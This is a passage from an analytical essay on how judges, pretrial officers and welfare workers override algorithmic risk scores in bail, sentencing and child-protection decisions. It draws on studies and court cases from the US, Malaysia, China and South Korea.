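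The two trials cannot establish that judges are harsher than the tool when they hear only from the police and more lenient when they also hear from the defence. Utah's judges may look harsh partly because the local table that turns scores into recommendations is lenient. But the contrast between the trials does show that an override need not be a response to anything the defendant has said.

### Comparing judges and tools at equal release rates

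Older research suggests that courts would do better to follow a good tool. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), such models predicted missed court dates better than judges did, and could have reduced detention and racial disparities. The simulation assumed that the model's decisions always took effect, but in a real court the judge can override them.

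In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges' overrides of bail recommendations using data from a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a bail tool. The judges were supposed to release most people while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. They often departed from the tool's recommendation, in both directions.

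Comparing how many released defendants miss court or are arrested again would be unfair, because a judge can lower that number by releasing fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, of whom 112 (16%) miss court or are arrested again. The researchers consider what would happen if the 700 people with the lowest risk scores were released instead. If only 95 of them would miss court or be arrested again, the tool has done better, and the difference can't be due to releasing fewer people. A judge who overrode the tool only because they preferred to release more people would score the same as the tool in this comparison.

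The judge detained some of the 700 people whom the tool would have released, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done if released. They relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, which means that every judge sees a similar mix of people. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, 10% get into trouble under a judge who releases 70% of them, 11% under one who releases 80%, and 12% under one who releases 90%. Extending this trend in a straight line gives a rate of about 13% for a judge who releases them all. The method depends on the trend continuing, but Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with several other ways of extending it.

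On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the sample had 62 judges, so only about six did better than the tool.

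### What the better judges knew

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, for people with similar recorded characteristics. The better judges were no more experienced and did not differ much in age, background or politics, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They were spread evenly from the strictest to the most lenient.

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from the information the tool had, which excluded anything heard only in court. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than the predicted ones, so these judges must have been using something useful that the tool lacked. The other judges did worse than the model's predictions of their decisions, so what they learned in court, or how they used it, made them less accurate.

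In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Similarly, court records show that the less accurate judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on aggravating factors, which predict more. They also relied more on cash bail, while the more accurate judges more often ordered treatment or counselling. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

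Knowing about someone's mental health does not by itself justify a stricter decision. PRA, an American research organisation, found that bail tools predict equally well whether or not a defendant has a mental illness or a drug problem. It advises courts to use this information to arrange support, not to override a score. Similarly, the better judges seem to have used such facts partly to choose conditions that might help.

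### Why the trial and the override study point different ways

In the Wisconsin trial, the judge appears to decide better than the tool, while in Angelova and colleagues' study most judges appear to do worse than the tool. Much of this conflict comes from how each study sets the tool's threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in only 25% when deciding without the tool. A tool that recommends cash bail for more people will usually recommend it needlessly for more people, even if it ranks them well by risk.

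A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that 250 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

| | Judge | Tool at its own threshold | Tool at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People required to pay cash bail | 250 | 360 | 250 |
| Of these, needlessly | 150 | 215 | 140 |
| Future arrestees given a signature bond | 150 | 105 | 140 |

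At its own threshold, the tool recommends needless bail for 65 more people than the judge imposes it on. When the threshold is adjusted so that the tool recommends bail as often as the judge imposes it, the tool recommends needless bail less often than the judge and also misses fewer cases where bail is needed. A county with such a tool should probably keep the scores and change the table that converts them into recommendations.

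This cannot be the whole explanation, because the PSA seems to have ranked people poorly in Dane County. The mid-Atlantic city used a different tool, and a judge can outperform a weak tool more easily than a strong one. The studies also examined different decisions, since the Wisconsin judges were choosing whether to require cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues looked at who was released. The difference in outcomes probably matters less. The main Wisconsin results concern new arrests, while Angelova and colleagues combined arrests with missed court dates, but their results were similar when they counted each separately.

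The studies also answer different questions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish whether a tool predicts better than a judge from whether a judge decides better with its help. The trial addresses both questions. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city already had the tool, so that study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it. It shows how widely judges differ, which is a reason not to generalise from a trial in one county.

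### Release recommendations in New York City

New York City's tool predicts whether people will return to court. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. An arraignment is the hearing at which a judge first decides on release. The tool recommended release on recognisance, meaning on a promise to return, in 88% of cases. Judges followed that recommendation much less often when the charge was serious:

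| | Violent felony | Nonviolent felony | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on recognisance | 79% | 77% | 92% |
| Judges granted it, across all cases | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| Judges granted it when the tool recommended it | 30% | 51% | 83% |

In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for almost equal shares of Black, Hispanic and white defendants (78%, 78% and 77%), but judges' decisions differed considerably between the groups. Judges followed the recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants, 32% of the Hispanic defendants and 43% of the white defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 44%, 39% and 29% respectively.

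The Data Collaborative for Justice links the gap between racial groups to judges giving some facts too much weight. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation if the person had earlier warrants, earlier convictions or no stable home, even though the tool had already accounted for criminal history and housing. Because these facts are more common in some racial groups than others, counting them again widens the gap.

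These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they do not prove that the judges were wrong. A judge might reasonably worry more about releasing someone accused of a violent crime, even if that person is likely to return to court. But Imai, Jiang and colleagues cite New York as a place where the law directed judges to focus on the risk of a missed court date. Under such a rule, the seriousness of the charge should matter only to the extent that it makes people less likely to return.

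Release rates also varied by borough. Among people charged with a nonviolent felony whom the tool recommended for release, those in the Bronx were 1.8 times as likely to be released as those in Manhattan or Staten Island.

### The cost of a lenient decision

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that fear of blame is one reason judges hesitate to release people. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which some bail cases came with a recommendation and others did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less blame when they follow a recommendation, because they can point to the tool's advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

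This works against anyone who asks for an exception from a strict recommendation. New Orleans's table assigns the shoplifter to intensive supervision, and a judge who relaxes it because of the hospital letter has no such protection if the shoplifter is arrested again. A judge who is stricter than the tool takes much less risk, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done under the recommended conditions.

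Kentucky judges' use of risk scores rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as officials' support for the tool declined, according to Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation, summarised in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). Esthappan also interviewed 27 judges in four large courts and found that they cited scores selectively, to justify strict decisions. This is hard to reconcile with a national survey, also described by Esthappan, in which 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool. Judges may be more likely to remember citing a score than ignoring one, which could explain the discrepancy.

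### What closer adherence might do

If judges mostly override in the strict direction, following the tool more closely should mean releasing more people. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) looked at how this would affect crime. About 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judge's area, age and earlier job explained some of this variation, but the researchers found no explanation for half of it.

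The judges who followed the recommendations most released more than three times as many people as those who followed them least, but the reoffending rate did not differ between the people assigned to each group. The comparison includes everyone assigned to a judge, released or not, so it avoids the selective labels problem as long as the judges received similar cases. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people and reduce racial disparities, with no effect on public safety, if they followed the tool more often.

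This is good evidence that many of the strict overrides were unnecessary, though a few could have prevented serious harm without noticeably changing the average. The evidence also covers only recommendations to release. When a tool recommends strict conditions, as the PSA does for the shoplifter in New Orleans, following it more closely would lead to stricter treatment.

In *Detention or Dissent*, Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) examined 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom, including the reasons judges gave for departing from the PSA. Judges often departed from it, and were more likely to do so when the defendant was already under monitoring or faced several alleged offences. Most people were either detained or released under the strictest monitoring, even when the tool rated them as lower risk.

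The PSA already adds points for a charge pending at the time of arrest, and people under monitoring will often have one. A judge who is stricter because of the monitoring may therefore count much the same fact twice. The PSA does not use the number of alleged offences, so a judge who considers it is adding new information. It is unclear whether that information improves the prediction, since the number partly reflects how many charges the prosecutor decided to bring.

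### Overrides before the judge sees the case

A pretrial officer may change a bail recommendation before the judge reads it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the bail system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most of the Virginia interviewees were pretrial officers, who interview defendants in jail and calculate their scores, or the officers' supervisors. Under Virginia's bail tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, an officer may depart from the recommendation because of aggravating or mitigating circumstances. The officer must give the court written reasons, which a defence lawyer can at least read and answer.

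Riley also found informal changes, some of which leave no record. Virginia's tool asks whether a defendant works at least 20 hours a week or cares for a child or another relative. One officer thought the question was about whether someone's time had structure, and did not care whether the job came with tax forms. On that reading, a man paid in cash for odd jobs counts as employed, but a stricter officer might record him as unemployed, and the judge sees only the resulting score.

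The first officer may well have a more accurate picture of the man's life than the form gives. But this kind of adjustment depends on which officer interviews him, and it is much harder to challenge than a written override. If an officer interprets a question against him, the man may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

Tools that need no interview also leave room for interpretation. The PSA uses violent convictions as a factor, but local staff or agencies must decide which crimes count as violent. A manager in another state told Riley that counties there interpreted the same factors differently. When a tool does require an interview, the interview may not happen for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that people had refused them. A judge may then treat the missing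 score as a sign that the defendant didn't cooperate.

Racial disparity has fallen in some places where officers kept their discretion. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* covers more than 650,000 federal cases from 2004 to 2024. Racial disparity in recommendations to detain fell by 75%, with a lasting drop after the federal courts fully adopted a risk tool in 2011. Other changes over those 20 years may have contributed, but the result suggests that officers can become more consistent when they use a tool to structure their work.

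### New facts and facts counted twice

Overrides can improve decisions when a judge has relevant information that the tool lacks, but they are likely to make decisions worse when the judge reacts again to something already in the score. Suppose defendants with a clean attendance record have a 10% risk of missing court, or odds of 1 to 9, and one earlier missed hearing doubles the odds to 2 to 9. For a defendant with one missed hearing, the tool counts it and gives a risk of 18%. A judge who then notices the missed hearing in the file and doubles the odds again will treat the risk as 31%.

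In the shoplifter's case, the same event can lead to either kind of override. A judge who is stricter because the shoplifter missed court last year is counting the missed hearing twice, since it is already in the score, but one who is more lenient because the shoplifter was in hospital that day is using information the score doesn't include. The judge can check the PSA printout to see whether the score already covers a reason for departing from the recommendation.

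A judge can be right to give a known fact more weight than the tool does. The tool's weight could be wrong for a particular county because of distribution shift, as with the missed-court score in Pennington County. A judge may also agree with the predicted risk but think the possible harm is unusually serious, which is a disagreement about values. Angelova and colleagues' method allows for judges who want to release more or fewer people, but most of the judges they studied still did worse than the tool.

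A judge's power to override the tool therefore protects the shoplifter less than a right to be treated as an exception would. The judge may use it for or against him, and judges in New York, Utah and New Jersey often used it to be stricter than the tool recommended. His chances also depend on which judge he gets, since only about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city improved on the tool by overriding it.

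A defendant with a document to show may have better odds than judges' overall record on overrides suggests. Angelova and colleagues measured each judge's overrides together, so a judge who was usually right when relying on hospital letters but usually wrong when following hunches could still have performed worse than the tool. Torres and colleagues recorded judges' reasons, while Angelova and colleagues estimated what defendants would have done. Researchers would need to match the reason for each override with an estimate of its effect to learn how often a hospital letter improves a decision.

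## Departing from recommended sentences

Even if a judge knew for certain what a defendant would do in the future, most of the sentencing decision would remain, because punishment also depends on how much the person is to blame for what they have already done. Bail is different in this respect, since a judge who knew what the defendant would do before trial would have little left to decide.

Suppose two cousins commit a burglary. The younger, aged 19, went along with the plan and has a 50% chance of a new conviction within three years. The older, aged 45, came up with it and has a 15% chance. A judge who cared only about preventing crime would lock up the 19-year-old for longer, while a judge who cared only about blame would lock up the 45-year-old for longer, even if both accepted the percentages as exactly right.

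At sentencing, a tool can predict someone's behaviour correctly and still recommend the wrong sentence. This also makes overrides harder to evaluate than at bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence, so researchers cannot treat a sentence as the judge's prediction. If the younger cousin gets probation and reoffends, the judge has not necessarily made a mistake.

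The New Orleans shoplifter's age can also count both for and against him. Being 22 adds points to his risk score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and more easily led. His hospital letter would hardly matter at sentencing, since a missed hearing has no bearing on how blameworthy the theft was.

Under one common compromise, which the American Law Institute adopted in its model sentencing code, the offender's blameworthiness sets the upper and lower limits of the sentence, and the risk of reoffending influences the choice within those limits.

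### How far the right to an individual sentence reaches

The American doctrine of individualised sentencing began with the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, because it left no room to consider the offender's character and record or the circumstances of the crime. Cen and Raghavan take the case to mean that a rule that regularly produces exceptions is unacceptable when the penalty is death.

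*Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) is closer to the problem of a tool with fixed inputs. Sandra Lockett, aged 21, waited in a car while an accomplice robbed a pawnshop and shot its owner. Ohio's statute let the judge spare her life only if the victim had induced the killing, if she had acted under duress or strong provocation, or if mental deficiency had largely caused the offence. The statute did not list her age or her minor part in the crime. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence and held that the sentencer must be free to consider anything about her or the crime that she offered as a reason for mercy. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), the Court added that a judge may not refuse to consider such evidence but may decide how much weight to give it.

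The Court declined to extend the requirement to prison terms in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991). Ronald Harmelin, who had no earlier felony convictions, had received a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. Five of the nine justices held that he had no right to an individual sentence, because the death penalty differs in kind from all others.

Evan Miller was 14 when he took part in killing a neighbour, and Alabama law required a sentence of life without parole. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Supreme Court held that no law may make that sentence mandatory for someone under 18, because the judge must be able to consider the offender's youth. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), it held that this discretion is enough. The judge need not find that the child is beyond reform or explain on the record how youth affected the sentence.

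A few state courts, including those of Washington and Michigan, have used their state constitutions to protect people slightly older than 18. Otherwise, an adult facing a mandatory prison term has no constitutional right to an exception, however unusual the case. The legislature decides whether a judge can make one.

### Guidelines with a way out

Many American legislatures have provided for exceptions through sentencing guidelines, which in their fullest form work in four steps:

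1. An official scores the offence and the person's record on a worksheet, which gives a recommended range, such as 30 to 37 months.
2. The judge hears both sides and may choose any sentence within the range.
3. If the range does not suit the case, the judge may depart from it, upwards or downwards, and must give written reasons.
4. Either side can appeal, and a higher court considers whether the reasons support the sentence.

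When Congress set up the federal sentencing guidelines in 1984, it allowed judges to depart from them in circumstances "of a kind, or to a degree" that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered, which is close to a legal definition of an exception. The guidelines have been advisory since 2005. In November 2025 the Commission removed departures as a separate step, so judges now calculate the range and then weigh everything else under the general factors in the statute.

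Judges' willingness to make exceptions depends partly on what appeal courts expect of them. As a student, Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy, left it after some months, finished his degree and started a business. Prosecutors charged him years later. The recommended range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months' probation. An appeal court overturned the sentence because so large a departure needed extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court restored the probation in *Gall v. United States* (2007) and rejected that test, though it agreed that a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one. Staying within the range is still safer for a judge, because appeal courts may presume that such a sentence is reasonable.

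Virginia judges must give written reasons for sentencing outside the recommended range, but state law bars appeals on the grounds that a judge did not follow the guidelines or explain a departure. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* covers 17,867 sentences from the year to June 2025. Judges agreed with the guidelines in 81.4% of them, went below in 9.6% and went above in 9.0%. Agreement ranged from 63% in Arlington to 90% in the Radford area.

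Judges' written reasons often explain little. The most common reason for going either below or above the range was that the judge had accepted a plea agreement. Judges also often attributed leniency to "judicial discretion", which only names the power they were using. The Commission could find no written reason for about one in five sentences below the range and one in seven above it. (Its totals for departures differ slightly from page to page.) A missing explanation does not affect the sentence, because nobody can appeal on that ground.

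Even so, the Commission studies the reasons when it revises the guidelines, and a common ground for mercy can become part of them. Since July 2021, if a judge finds that a defendant has shown remorse, accepted responsibility or substantially helped the authorities, the bottom of the range drops to zero if it was three years or less and is halved if it was higher. Judges used this provision in 17.8% of cases, and in just over half of those the sentence would otherwise have counted as a departure. Had judges imposed the same sentences without the provision, nearly twice as many would have been recorded as below the range.

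### Virginia's diversion tool

Virginia also has a tool that recommends keeping some people out of prison. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it planned to divert the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders. In July 2002 it began using a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies. *Judging Risk*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, quotes a description of Virginia as "the leading innovator among American states" in this use of risk scores.

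A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points. If the total is below a cutoff, the first page of the judge's worksheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which means probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail. The original scoring added 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for five or more earlier periods of incarceration, so on those two items a 22-year-old who had never been locked up scored higher than a 50-year-old who had been locked up five times.

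*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with otherwise similar people just above it. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44% of the cases in which the tool made it.

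Next, they compared sentences before and after July 2002, using people whom the tool did not cover to allow for other changes in those years. If sentences had fallen by 5% in both groups, for example, the tool would not explain the fall. They found no overall change in incarceration or sentence length for the people it covered, because more time in prison for people with high scores cancelled out the leniency towards people with low ones. The designers had intended the tool only to make sentences lighter, but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason for prison. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

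Judges departed from the tool most noticeably for young defendants. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison, whether or not the tool had recommended it. Women and unemployed people were also more likely to avoid it. Among defendants the tool had not recommended for an alternative to jail or prison, Black defendants were about three points less likely to receive one than similar white defendants, so judges' discretion also disadvantaged some people because of race.

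Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from additional information about criminal records to test whether judges were correcting the tool's predictions. This score did not explain why judges departed from the recommended sentences. Mercy, or a belief that some defendants were less to blame, fits the pattern better, particularly for young people, with whom judges were lenient despite their higher risk. In studies where bail judges do worse than tools, some apparent prediction errors may likewise reflect a reluctance to jail young people.

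Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Incarceration of people under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older people, rather than the actual four. But the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall. By departing from the tool's recommendations, judges spared many young people incarceration but also jailed many low-risk people who would otherwise have been diverted.

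The state has since replaced the original score with two, one for drug offences and one for theft and fraud, and has dropped employment and marital status as factors. Judges still follow about half of the recommendations. According to the Commission, the tool recommended an alternative for 49% of the 4,225 people it scored in the year to June 2025. Of the people recommended for an alternative, 49.3% received one and roughly 1,000 did not.

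Most of those 1,000 had no right to an explanation, because the duty to explain here protects the guidelines rather than the people whom the tool recommended for mercy. A judge who disregards the tick and imposes the ordinary prison term is still within the traditional range, so the Commission counts the sentence as agreement and requires no written reason.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders can only raise the top of the sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with high scores. In the latest year, 133 people scored high enough for this, but judges did not go above the ordinary range in 115 of those cases. They needed no formal exception to do this, because the bottom of the range had not changed.

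### Malaysia's recommended terms

Since February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used a tool that recommends the sentence itself. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported that the tool at first covered drug possession and rape, and that its purpose was parity in sentencing.

*AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, describes a related system that courts in Peninsular Malaysia began to introduce in 2021. The judge enters facts such as the offender's age, job, marital status and record, and the quantity of any drugs. The software compares these with past cases from Sabah and Sarawak and recommends a sentencing range. It therefore estimates what earlier judges would have done rather than predicting what the offender will do. This avoids treating risk as blame, but if earlier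 judges were too harsh, the recommendation will be too.

In the first case, a man named Denis had possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool recommended ten months in prison. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected that using it breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment. The magistrate used it anyway, but imposed twelve months. SoyaCincau (2020) reported that the same magistrate followed a nine-month recommendation in another case that day.

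The magistrate said the extra two months were meant to send a clear message to offenders and would-be offenders. That reason would apply equally to anyone convicted of the same offence, so it does not identify anything exceptional about Denis. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. Later defendants can therefore learn very little from either departure.

A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur also went above the recommendation in 2021, fining Adrian Kheung RM1,800 for hurting someone when the tool had suggested RM800 to RM1,000. But in 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence that matched the tool's advice. The appellant, Sukerdi bin Damit, had possessed 0.07 grams of methamphetamine and argued that the recommended term was excessive. The court answered that the magistrate had applied the correct principles and considered everything relevant.

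Denis and Sukerdi received the same ten-month recommendation, although Sukerdi had seven times as much of the drug. Their records or other details may explain this. A defendant who wanted to argue that the recommendation did not fit him would need to know how much each fact counted.

These cases do not show how often judges depart from the recommended sentence. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reports the best available figure, which comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. In the cases the institute analysed from the two states, judges followed the recommendation only a third of the time, and in some of the other cases they gave lighter sentences than the tool suggested. The institute also thought five years of training data, from 2014 to 2019, was rather little.

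### China's alerts for unusual sentences

In Malaysia a judge can simply disregard the recommendation. Some Chinese courts have added a check on judges who disregard recommendations. Since July 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar earlier cases before deciding certain kinds of case, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020). Local courts use various programs, including the Xiao Baogong Intelligent Sentencing Prediction System, mentioned in the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China*.

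Suppose a judge drafts a two-year sentence for a theft, and the software finds that most similar cases ended in three to four years. According to the University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork, this divergence can trigger a warning, and some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must then justify the departure. In a version described by The Diplomat (2019), the warning also went to the judge's superiors, who could begin a review of the judge's conduct. Courts used that version mainly for criminal sentences.

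EurAsian Times reported in 2022 that judges throughout the country had to consult such a system in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its advice. The reported requirement goes well beyond the 2020 guidance, and practice probably differs between courts.

The system has a legitimate aim, since two people who commit the same theft should not get very different sentences because they had different judges. An alert could also catch a careless or corrupt sentence before it takes effect. But a sentence is also unusual when the person's circumstances are exceptional, and the comparison cannot distinguish that sentence from a careless or corrupt one. Which sentences look unusual depends largely on which cases count as similar, which internal court authorities often decide. If they match thefts by value and criminal record, a man who stole to pay for his child's medicine will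 be compared with professional thieves, and his judge will have to explain why he got a lighter sentence.

The alerts could also become stricter over time without anyone deciding they should. If the software flags the most lenient 10% of sentences and judges respond by raising them, the next set of similar cases will contain fewer lenient sentences. A sentence that drew no warning last year may then trigger one.

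Nobody appears to have measured how many deserved exceptions the alerts prevent. The nearest evidence is in the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), which reports that prosecutors who see the recommended sentence first find it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might justify doing so. Psychologists call this anchoring. The same fieldwork found that the system seemed to make sentences more consistent and reduce arbitrary detention, so some defendants have probably benefited.

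### Limits and plans in 2026

Zhang Jun, president of China's Supreme People's Court, has said that software must remain an assistant. In a report to the National People's Congress on 9 March 2026, covered in Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that courts should develop AI systems for trials steadily and prudently. The report is a policy statement, so defendants cannot enforce it. It also does not restrict the alerts, because a judge who must justify an unusual sentence to a supervisor still formally makes the decision.

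South Korea is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 its Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap whose tasks include improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. *Governing adjudication with AI* (Choi and Oh, 2026) reviews the Korean research on predicting judgments and finds that lawyers and engineers worked almost entirely separately. No study had authors from both professions, and none of the legal work evaluated a Korean model.

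Choi and Oh want developers to treat blameworthiness, reason-giving and judicial independence as design requirements, instead of adding safeguards afterwards. They also want guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence to be predicted as three separate tasks, because a tool that learned only from final sentences could not show whether a long term reflected a more serious charge or a harsher view of the offender.

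Korea's sentencing guidelines are not binding, but judges who depart from them must state their reasons in the judgment. The courts could quite easily extend that duty to departures from software recommendations, so the effect of such duties elsewhere matters for the roadmap.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

A drawback of requiring judges to explain departures is that following the recommendation takes less work. If a written justification takes 15 minutes, four departures add an hour to a judge's day. A judge with a mild doubt may decide that departing is not worth the trouble, and a person whose case is only somewhat unusual will then get the standard sentence.

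Virginia's experience suggests that this effect can be small. Stevenson and Doleac note that since 2009, the legislature's formal evaluation of judges for reappointment has included their compliance with the guidelines. Judges have therefore had a career reason to comply, in addition to avoiding paperwork. Yet agreement with the guidelines has stayed at about 80% since 2000. The pressure may be too weak to matter because judges can write "judicial discretion" or nothing at all. A stricter duty to explain departures might produce better reasons and fewer departures.

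Judges might divert more people if they had to explain each refusal, but comparing that 80% with the 49% of diversion recommendations they follow does not prove it. The guideline ranges are wide and follow past sentencing practice, whereas the diversion tool recommends that judges depart from it.

Who reads a judge's explanation probably matters more than the effort of writing it. In the federal courts, a defendant can use the judge's reasons in an appeal. In Virginia, judges' reasons go to a commission that can change the guidelines for everyone. When a Chinese judge's explanation goes to a supervisor with power over that judge, it is safest for the judge to change the draft, and the defendant may never learn that the judge first had a lighter sentence in mind.

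Requiring judges to explain only their departures also arguably leaves out the people who need reasons most, the defendants who receive the recommended sentence. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), argues that a court's authority depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend, and that a statistical output cannot supply one, however accurate it is on average. If that is right, a judge who follows a recommendation owes the defendant an explanation as much as one who departs from it.

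Giving full reasons for every sentence would take a lot of court time, but the duty can be limited to cases where the defendant asks for a different sentence. American federal law already does something like this. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court said that when a defendant presents a serious argument for a different sentence, the judge will normally explain why they rejected it, even if the sentence is within the recommended range. The explanation can be very short. In a 2018 case about reducing a sentence, the Court accepted little more than a ticked form.

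Under such a rule, the younger cousin's lawyer could argue that he was 19 and had followed an older relative. The judge would have to answer that argument even when rejecting it, so refusing the exception would take about as much writing as granting it. To go above the recommendation, the judge would need a reason specific to the cousin, and deterring other burglars would not be enough.

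## When officials override risk scores outside the courts

Many laws rely on welfare clerks and police officers to catch a tool's mistakes. These officials often have a supervisor to satisfy and a queue of people waiting when they reject a recommendation, while a sentencing judge who rejects one may have to write a paragraph of reasons.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that assign people to oversee such algorithms. Green argued that people cannot do this job, and that because lawmakers assume they can, agencies adopt bad tools and leave frontline staff to take the blame for the results.

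The first claim rests largely on research into automation bias, which leads people either to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm (an omission error) or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (a commission error). Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the software. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Explanations may not help either, because people sometimes trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with an explanation. Green also finds that when officials override a tool, as many bail judges do, they usually make the decision worse.

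### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

To test whether officials catch a tool's mistakes, researchers need to know which scores are wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally gave them a way to identify those scores.

Allegheny County's call workers answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect, and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on county records about the family. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the call. If the placement score is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as "mandatory", but the worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

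The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts. For example, a family with three earlier reports could have appeared to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the scores workers had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

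Workers did not simply follow the displayed score, which would have led them to investigate calls with the same score equally often, whether or not it was right. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited opened a case for more than half of the underrated families and 15% of the others, so the call workers had apparently noticed a real need.

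Workers were less good at noticing exaggerated risk. Overstated scores made no clear difference to their decisions except at the top of the scale. There, they investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those the fault had wrongly marked. Some of the wrongly marked families they investigated may have needed it anyway, since a family just below the cutoff can still be at high risk.

Green acknowledges that these workers corrected many errors, but points to a larger body of evidence that people are bad at correcting algorithmic errors. The study also covers only one kind of mistake, a score that differs from the one the tool should have produced. Workers could detect such mistakes by checking the county's records, which still held the correct facts. It is harder to recognise an exception, where every input about a family is accurate but the prediction is still misleading.

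### Racial disparities with and without the workers

A second group of researchers asked whether Allegheny's workers made the tool's decisions more or less equal between Black and white children. The county then told them that their data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the work with the corrected data:

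| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, if it sent on every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, if it sent on only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

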